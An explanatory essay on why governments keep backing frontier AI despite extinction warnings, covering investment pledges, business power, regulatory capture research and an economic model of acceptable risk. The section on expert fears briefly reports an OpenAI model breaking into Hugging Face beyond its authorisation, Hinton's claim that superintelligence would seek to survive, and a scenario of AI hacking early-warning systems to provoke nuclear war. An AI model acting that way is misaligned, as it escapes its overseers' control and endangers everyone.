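# Why governments may back AI development despite extinction risk: investment and money as a political force

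## The claim that investment makes governments accept extinction risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. Some AI researchers think these systems or their successors could lead to human extinction. Governments could restrict the work but have mostly let it continue. One explanation is that AI companies and their partners bring very large investments and promise economic growth, so governments that want both have a reason not to restrict them.

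India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. On the second day, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a total dereliction of duty (*AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). On the same day, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of AI investment in the country over the next two years.

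The summit ended with a nonbinding declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted, as Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Frontier companies also made voluntary commitments to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors but that it never reached the official outcome. India's hopes for investment are not needed to explain another weak text, because the three earlier summits in the series had also produced only voluntary agreements from companies.

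### Three versions of the claim

Russell had made the argument about money more directly two months before. In December 2025 he said that policymakers hear some experts "dangling $50 billion checks", while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about them, has none. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* points to the industry's fierce and nearly uniform opposition to a Californian safety bill. Its argument is about lobbying (instrumental power), whereas the investment Russell describes influences governments even if nobody lobbies (structural power). Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks more broadly why society gives private companies such power over the human future.

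People who make the claim tend to run together three different accounts of what goes on in an official's head.

On one account, money makes officials disbelieve the risk. The remark about cheques fits this account because it concerns whose expertise officials trust. Such disbelief is common. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said in an interview that AI has serious negative impacts but that they "do not include an army of evil robots". *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on superintelligence, describes meeting Washington policymakers who think that the companies have their AI under control. Neither source shows that money caused these beliefs. Obernolte may find the scenario implausible, as do many people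 with no financial stake in AI.

In a harsher account, officials believe the warning and go ahead anyway. Russell gave this version at a side event the day after his AFP interview, as reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said AI's creators tell governments that their technology has a 25% chance of killing everyone, and governments answer, "Oh, go ahead, that's great." Russell was satirizing how governments behave, and he named no official who had accepted such a figure. Proving this account would require a record of a government taking the risk seriously, weighing it against the expected gains and choosing the gains.

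Officials may instead never weigh the risk at all. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC in late 2026 that awareness had grown but that no government had realised what would happen in the next few years, according to Hindustan Times' *Extinction in few years*. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests this could happen because policymakers assume that the companies are handling the problem, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix it. Money would then matter mainly by taking up officials' time, since ministers who are busy announcing data centres have less time for other issues.

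These accounts call for different remedies. Better information could help officials who have never looked at the risk, and independent advisers could help those who get their advice from the companies, but neither would change the mind of a government that knows the risk and wants the growth. Russell is inconsistent about whether governments already understand the issue. He told AFP that it "really helps" if they do and that this was why he had come to India, which makes little sense if they already understand it and have accepted the risk.

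Money also influences the companies, which is easy to confuse with its effect on governments. Russell says that the chief executives would like to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone. In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. On this view, only the state could release them, by binding everybody at once. One chief executive told Russell that he did not expect governments to do this until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he regarded this as the best case.

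The claim is false in its absolute form, because governments do sometimes stop a product. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both down for all users. The ban lasted under three weeks, and the stated concern was hacking. So the US government was willing to interrupt a leading company's business over a near-term security problem. It is harder to say whether it would do so for longer, over a risk that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

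### Why some experts fear extinction, and who doubts it

Russell's argument starts from how developers build these systems. They train a model on vast amounts of text to make it capable and try to add safety afterwards, which he told Mint's audience "just absolutely doesn't work". He roughly defines intelligence as the ability to act successfully in pursuit of one's own interests. If a system's objectives differ from those of humans, it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent. He compares this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

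In the podcast that Gardels describes, Russell separates two thresholds. The first, which is harder to notice, comes when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time researchers need to solve the problem of control. Most of the people he talks to think we have already passed it. The second comes when an AI system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever people want. Gardels takes the events of July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face, as a sign that the worry is no longer theoretical. The break-in shows a system going beyond what its makers authorised, but that is a long way from extinction, and the steps between are conjecture. One is Hinton's claim, in Fortune, that a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans) would have a strong desire to survive. Another comes from a computer science professor in Geo News' *Doomsday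 tech* (2026), who says AI could hack early-warning systems and so convince people to start a nuclear war.

Two public statements show how far concern about extinction risk extends. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from 2023, calls reducing that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and asks for no particular law, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it. The second statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, debated this proposal with Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates. The show Cognitive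 Revolution also carried the debate, under the title *Superintelligence*.

Numerical estimates of extinction risk are harder to find than signed warnings. In the best-known survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. That survey predates all of today's frontier models, and more recent figures come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has warned of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to The Standard's *Address concerns over potential AI threats*.

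In New Delhi Russell said that some companies publicly put the risk at 10–20%, and that engineers inside them had told him 60 or 70%. He compared these figures with a limit of one in 10 million per year for European nuclear plants and concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures Mint reports actually give a factor of 1 million to 7 million, and he was comparing a one-off probability with an annual rate. If the engineers are right, the gap would be enormous either way, but a handful of private remarks is weak evidence of what engineers in general believe.

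Several specialists are unconvinced. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel as Russell, does not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wants work on vulnerabilities to start now. The Standard cites Andrew Rogoyski, who thinks advanced AI is nowhere near as versatile as humans and may disappoint because of its cost. It also cites Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who argues that "Terminator scenarios" distract from harms already happening.

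Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues that AI firms use unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. If so, a government that ignored the warnings would be resisting corporate influence rather than giving in to it. Russell agrees that most of the warnings come from chief executives, but he thinks those executives are frightened. Obsolete argues that a licensing regime might favour established companies, but that no company wants more legal liability, and that the Californian bill the industry fought relied on liability. Ahmed's suspicion is therefore somewhat plausible for licensing but much less so for liability laws.

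### How much money is at stake

Three kinds of investment figure circulate, and some are much firmer than others. An investment pledge is a public promise to spend a stated sum in a place, often over many years, and is rarely binding. Planned spending is what a company tells its shareholders to expect, usually for the current year. Capital expenditure is money a company has already spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

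India's $200 billion is less certain than any of these figures because it is a minister's expectation. The government's own account, the Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026), says the money is "likely to flow", and Kariappa (2026), in *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, warns that it "is not a single cheque". Reports also differ on how much has been committed. AFP reported that investors had already committed roughly $90 billion of it, while NDTV's *Over $200 Billion In AI-Related Investment In 2 Years* gives $70 billion committed and another $90 billion announced. The Tribune reported that by the end of the week Vaishnaw was claiming over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and $20 billion in venture capital.

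Two Indian conglomerates account for much of the total. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, according to Nolan. Spread evenly, those promises would amount to about $50 billion over the minister's two-year period, a quarter of his figure. Neither company builds frontier models, so India could want their data centres without having any view on extinction risk. However, the government did try to attract such investment with a 21-year tax holiday for companies that provide cloud services from data centres in India, according to NDTV.

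The American technology companies are spending far more. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report, lists how much four of them spent on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the full-year forecasts that the same four companies gave investors at the end of October.

| Company | Spent, January–September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
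|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $132bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $106bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $83.1bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $496.7bn | $720–740bn |

The total for the same nine months of 2025 was $257.4 billion. Fitzgerald's own count of spending so far in 2026 is higher, at over $515 billion, because he includes finance leases, under which a company pays for an asset over time. In the third quarter alone, the four spent more than India hoped to attract in two years. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their spending that quarter at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year before.

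These totals include spending unrelated to AI. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The totals also leave out other large builders, such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. And they are worldwide sums, whereas pledges are useful to politicians because they are tied to a particular place.

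Companies also change their spending plans. In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by July they expected to spend $720–745 billion. In October Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity. If plans for the current year can change this much, a promise for 2035 is weak evidence of what a company will spend. Contracts are firmer than plans. Google reported that, at the end of September, it had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases.

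LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America forecasts up to $1,163 billion of capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies in 2027. It is uncertain whether anyone will finance that. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' spending used nearly all the cash their operations produced, and Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. The four lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after their October results. A government that counts on this investment therefore depends on investors' confidence as well as on the companies' goodwill.

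### Rival explanations

Governments might let the work continue for reasons that have little to do with anyone's cheque.

- **Rivalry with China.** Officials may fear a rival's AI more than their own, in what Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, likens to the nuclear competition of the Cold War.
- **Sincere belief in the benefits.** Vaishnaw describes AI as a fifth industrial revolution that will reach farming, health care and education, and he may well mean it.
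- **Doubt about the risk.** An official who agrees with Wachter or Rogoyski needs no inducement to leave the companies alone.
- **Slow legislatures.** Lawmaking takes years, and frontier models change within months.

Some people who take the danger seriously also accept the first two arguments. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, delayed the training of his company's next model and called for more regulation in an essay. In the same essay, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* covers, he described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because its benefits are great. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so a cynic can discount his reasons, but a minister with no shares in the company could hold the same view.

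Investment is also hard to separate from these other motives. A government that wants to stay ahead of China will want data centres on its own soil, so it will welcome a pledge to build them even if the pledge didn't change its thinking. China itself is hard to fit into a simple explanation based on money, since Bove counts it, along with the EU, among the AI powers that have taken a stricter approach to regulation, while India and the United States have been more hands-off.

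## How investment and corporate money can influence a government

Companies have structural power over a government when it needs their investment, and instrumental power when they take deliberate political action such as lobbying, donating and hiring officials. Nearly all research on AI companies' political power concerns instrumental power, because it is much easier to observe.

### Structural power

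The classic account is *Politics and Markets* (1977) by Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist. Lindblom had helped found pluralism, the theory that policy results from bargaining among many competing interest groups. But in this book he argued that business has a privileged position no other group shares.

Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business* that every government wants jobs and output, because high unemployment or slow growth can bring it down. In a market economy, companies decide where to build, which technology to use and how many people to hire. A government cannot order them to invest; it can only make investing attractive with subsidies, tax breaks, infrastructure and helpful laws. An official who understands this, Lindblom wrote, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured". The official will consider how a proposed rule might affect investment before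 any company complains, and may quietly drop the rule.

In a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom added that the punishment for an unwelcome policy is automatic and needs no organised boycott. Each company that expects lower profits cuts its investment plans for its own reasons, and unemployment rises.

The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar view from a Marxist perspective in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977). He argued that officials need tax revenue and public support, that both depend on economic activity, and that economic activity depends on business confidence. Officials therefore protect business confidence even if they dislike business people. Block allowed for exceptions in depressions, when investment has already collapsed and companies have little left to withdraw, and in wars, when the government directs much of the economy itself. The chief executive who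 told Russell that governments would act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster made much the same prediction.

Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. Tesla had invested an estimated €5 billion in the factory, which was to start with 12,000 employees. The state's economy produced about €74 billion a year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, met the state's premier and economy minister, both Social Democrats. The state then had to change zoning plans, build roads, find water and move a railway station. Politicians in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which lost the factory to Brandenburg, argued over whose fault it was.

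German law still slowed the project. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but at the start of 2022 it had only provisional permits because environmental tests and appeals by local groups were unfinished. The factory opened that March. The officials, who badly wanted the investment, did a great deal to help it but did not set aside the permit rules.

### What weakens it, and what critics say

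A company has the most leverage before it builds, when it can still threaten to build elsewhere. Tesla could not have moved a half-finished factory to Poland. The same is true of a data centre, although its owner can still put the next one in another country. A company's leverage also depends on the type of rule, because building abroad lets it avoid a local planning rule but not a law that covers everyone who sells AI in the country.

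The number of investors also matters. If hundreds of companies invest in a country, no single company can bargain by threatening to leave, although all of them may hold back at once if they dislike a policy. AI investment is unusually concentrated, and a head of government can know the chief executives of all four big American spenders personally.

Voters who are paying attention can outweigh investors. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win on technical questions that the public ignores and to lose its advantage once an issue becomes prominent. Rules for testing AI models are highly technical, so by his argument business is likely to have the advantage unless they become a prominent issue.

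David Vogel made the best-known historical objection in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989). American companies lost a series of big fights over environmental and consumer protection in the late 1960s and early 1970s and then recovered their influence, which a constant privileged position cannot explain. Vogel thought that business was weaker when the public took prosperity for granted and stronger when people worried about the economy. But Lindblom did not claim that companies always win. According to Blokland, he thought in 1977 that government had been slowly gaining authority over business, a trend that soon reversed.

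The theory can also be hard to prove wrong, because a believer can fit almost any outcome into it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared Lindblom's argument to Catch-22, because in it democracy suffers if business gets its way and the economy suffers if business does not.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein modeled the idea mathematically in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988). They found that a government could move almost any amount of income from shareholders to workers without reducing investment if it taxed the profits that shareholders take out and spared those that companies reinvest. But investment falls if shareholders anticipate the tax.

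A small example shows why. Suppose a company has $100 of profit and can earn 10% by reinvesting it for a year.

| | Shareholders take it now | They reinvest and take it next year |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $110 |
| 20% tax on payouts in both years | $80 | $88 |
| 20% tax that starts next year | $100 | $88 |

If the tax applies in both years, shareholders still earn 10% by waiting, so the tax gives them no reason to stop investing. If they know the tax starts next year, they take the money now.

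The result concerns a tax on payouts, so it does not apply directly to safety rules. But it suggests that a long argument over a possible AI law could discourage more investment than the law itself, and that governments may have more room to act than they think. For example, a law on testing frontier models would not obviously stop Reliance, which makes none, from building data centres in India. An Indian minister might still fear that it would, and structural power depends on what officials expect companies to do.

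### Instrumental power and regulatory capture

Lindblom thought business had advantages in ordinary politics too. Companies can spend their funds on campaigns, lobbyists and advertising. They already have staff and offices, whereas citizens who want to organise must start from nothing in their spare time. Structural power also makes instrumental power easier to use, because officials who know executives from conversations about jobs and investment give them a hearing on other subjects.

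Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries buy. An industry wants subsidies or barriers to new competitors, and it can offer votes and campaign money in return.

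In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson described a problem that keeps the public from outbidding the industry. Suppose a rule is worth a total of $1 billion to five companies and costs 300 million people $5 each. The rule does more harm than good, because the public loses $1.5 billion. But each company gains $200 million and will readily pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save $5.

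Extinction risk does not fit this example neatly, because each person stands to lose far more than $5. But one person's letter barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, so even frightened people have reason to leave the work to others. Many people also doubt the risk, which makes the imbalance worse.

Capture is one kind of corporate influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest. A bad policy that officials chose for their own reasons does not count. Successful lobbying for a good policy does not count either, and regulators often need information that companies have. On this definition, a government that is lenient with AI companies because it hopes they will build data centres is a borderline case, since the companies may have gained from the decision without doing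 anything to bring it about.

### Evidence on the AI industry

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Nobody they contacted worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

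| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials adopting the views of a fashionable chief executive |
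| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to back candidates who oppose "misguided" regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commenting on one federal framework |

The sample was small and not random, and showing the experts a list may have prompted some of their answers. The table shows which channels these experts noticed, but it is weak evidence of how well each one works. It is also nearly three years old, and its low figure for donations predates most of the industry's election spending, including a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections).

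Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence these companies had. Wei and colleagues warn against citing their work as proof of capture.

Hiring is easier to document than most of these channels. Wei and colleagues cite the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied to exempt it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Another expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That looks bad, but Microsoft was one of the most important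 AI companies in the world and would have been at the forum anyway.

Some experts thought AI companies' hiring of government officials was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because the people who wrote the first rules would be very valuable to the companies.

Researchers have also looked for influence in press reports. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

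The method partly explains why that result looks so strong. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles with one another because they were about this subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI policy from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the Reuters stories, so the result depends heavily on which articles were chosen. The list is also broad. It includes hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking copyright law, and a company can do all of these without changing any regulator's mind.

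Two people read each article separately. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed or dropped the item. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has, so their work is most useful as a catalogue of mechanisms to look for.

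#### Do officials repeat what companies tell them?

Experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel, and it would matter a great deal if officials absorbed the industry's view of what is possible. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs of this in about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it.

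Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearings, is the clearest case of a senior politician who took the warnings seriously and still ruled out the strongest response, a pause. He thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that some experts wanted a pause, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush. His stated reason for ruling out a pause was that it was unrealistic, not that the country needed the money.

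Leach's evidence that these ideas came from industry is weaker. She notes that an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both said the AI genie is out of the bottle, but Booker said it two hearings earlier. One of the most extravagant claims about benefits came from Russell, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". She also writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but her own list has 21 witnesses and describes only eight of them simply as tech industry. She coded the testimony herself and reports no second coder. The hearings show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not whether either group got its ideas from the other.

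Birhane and colleagues found related arguments in the press. Of the 100 articles they examined, 16 included the claim that "regulation stifles innovation", 15 complained about red tape and 12 appealed to competitiveness. Officials who used the industry's framing most often appealed to competitiveness. An official worried about losing investment would naturally do the same, so we cannot distinguish persuasion from structural power from the wording alone.

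#### Do companies overwhelm regulators with information?

AI companies know things about their systems that governments do not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where officials feel they are losing. A company might also overwhelm a regulator with technical material that only its own staff can assess.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider written comments from anyone. The team collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

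In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual companies, which suggests that firms leave the legal argument to the groups that represent them. All types of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, produced over half of these self-citations.

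Tran and colleagues find little sign of companies capturing regulators through written comments alone. This is good evidence against that one mechanism, but it does not show that companies lack influence, because the team could not tell what effect the comments had, and many of the proposals have not led to any rule. Earlier research that they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more effect on final rules than others. Companies that can meet with a minister may also not need to make a well-documented case in writing.

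None of these four studies measures the influence Russell describes. Birhane and colleagues list "economic coercion of government", but they limited the category to explicit threats after a reader applied it to a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company. The press had reported that partnership as an attempt to build ties with the German government, and the team dropped the case. Wei and colleagues note that investment in legislators' home districts is a known form of influence and that their interviews did not cover it.

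### Rules that protect large companies

Stigler's theory gives some support to Ahmed's suspicion that large AI companies want strict rules in order to hold back smaller rivals.

Dickinson makes a general version of this argument. He argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have marveled at a new technology, grown afraid of it and then passed laws that entrench the established companies. Those companies have the most at stake and the most expertise, so they shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rely on general laws against fraud and harm, which courts can apply to any technology. That approach works for injuries where the victim can sue afterwards, but it offers little protection against extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a case.

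Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models above a certain size or cost, to spare small companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He thinks regulating frontier companies as a whole would be better than regulating particular models, and would also exempt small firms.

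Under Ball's own plan, private bodies licensed by the government would certify AI developers that chose to take part, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Ball presents this protection as an incentive to accept oversight. But the companies would very much like to have it anyway, so it is hard to tell whether it is a concession made to secure oversight or a gift to the industry.

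Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, which is closer to what Stigler described. One of the three said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps small rivals out. Another said that companies had no interest in such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, though the leading companies now have. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would bear the same costs.

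A company's lobbying should help show whether it wants strict rules as a barrier to rivals. If it does, it would lobby for them in private as well as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This counts against the theory that they secretly want to be regulated, though a company could still oppose most rules and favour the few that hurt its rivals.

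Safety advocates have money behind them too. Leach, who is highly critical of the industry, cites reporting on a $665 million cryptocurrency fortune at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence. Birhane and colleagues thank the MacArthur Foundation and several other philanthropies for supporting the research centre where some of them work. This money can pay for research, advertising and lobbyists, and a sceptical official has good reason to ask who is paying. But it gives its owners only instrumental power, because a foundation that moves its grants to another country does not take thousands of construction jobs with it.

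### Four tests

A large investment pledge and a favorable government decision can occur in the same country without one explaining the other. Four questions help to check whether they are linked.

1. Timing: did the pledge precede the decision?
2. Recorded reasons: do laws, speeches, minutes or private messages give the investment as a reason?
3. Terms of the deal: was the money conditional on the decision, or did the company threaten to withdraw it?
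4. Comparison with other governments: did governments without such pledges decide differently?

If a company pledged to invest only after a government made a decision, the pledge cannot have bought that decision. But the government may still have relaxed its rules in the hope of attracting investment, as India did with its tax holiday for cloud companies.

Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Growth and jobs are popular, so a minister may cite them for a decision that really rests on rivalry with China or on doubts about the risk. Private records are better evidence than speeches, but it proves little if they don't mention a fear of losing investment. If Lindblom was right, an official who drops a rule because of that fear may never write it down.

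Conditions attached to an investment are the strongest sign of a bargain. If a company says it will build only if a bill fails, and the bill then fails, the connection is hard to dismiss. But companies do bluff, and a legislator may have already opposed the bill. The absence of conditions rules out an explicit deal but not structural power, because a company with structural power can influence a government without asking for anything.

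Comparison is the only one of the four that shows what might have happened without the money. It works best between governments that are otherwise similar, such as two American states, or the same country before and after an investment pledge. Clean comparisons are rare because nearly every government now hopes for some AI investment. Still, if a government with no pledge and little prospect of one made the same decision for the same reasons, the money probably made little difference, even if the timing suggests otherwise.

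## How much extinction risk promised growth could justify

A government that assessed the risk of extinction honestly could still decide to proceed with AI if it expected enough in return. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk would be worth taking. His answers range from none to almost any risk short of certain death, depending mainly on how much people who are already well off gain from becoming richer and whether AI would also help people live longer.

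### Jones's stopping rule

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone each year it runs. Society chooses how many years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, their consumption then stays constant forever.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g, at a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs a price for life:

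v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar. Dividing u by u′ gives the value of a year of life in dollars, and dividing that by c gives v(c), the same value measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so society should stop when v(c) = g/δ. Population size and the weight given to the future cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

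Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, a standard figure in the US. That is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000, so v starts at 6.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year (g) and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction (δ). If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption (v = 6), the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

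- **Risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility).** If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means that consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- **Risk aversion of 2.** Now v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. This takes 4.5 years, and the total chance of extinction is about 4%.

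With an annual extinction risk of 1% and risk aversion of 3, society should run the AI for 2.4 years, which carries a total risk of about 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because each year of AI brings an expected loss worth 12% of consumption and a gain of 10%. Jones calls both annual risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can currently tell which is closer to the truth. An official who used his formula with logarithmic utility could therefore justify either 40 years of AI or none, depending on whether they assumed a 1% or 2% risk.

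### Why the answers differ so much

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Well-being is 6 today, would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled, and would reach only 7 if consumption were infinite. The average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that money could ever provide, so it makes little sense to risk losing that to gain the rest.

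Jones leans towards higher risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, a society offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) treats a risk aversion of 1.5 as realistic. In Jones's formula, that value would mean accepting about eight years of AI and an 8% risk of extinction. But nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption, so the choice of value depends partly on which conclusions seem absurd.

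The form of the risk matters too. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the danger keeps growing after AI is in use, as people get richer. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would then never develop AI, even if it raised growth to 30% a year.

Poorer people should be more willing to accept extinction risk in exchange for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5. To that person, a 2% risk from a year of AI is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so the year is well worth taking, whereas the average American should refuse it. India's government could therefore weigh the same risk as honestly as the US government and reach a different answer, though its citizens would also be imposing that risk on everyone else.

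### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's other model, society adopts AI once, and everyone either dies immediately or survives and enjoys faster growth from then on. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
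|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

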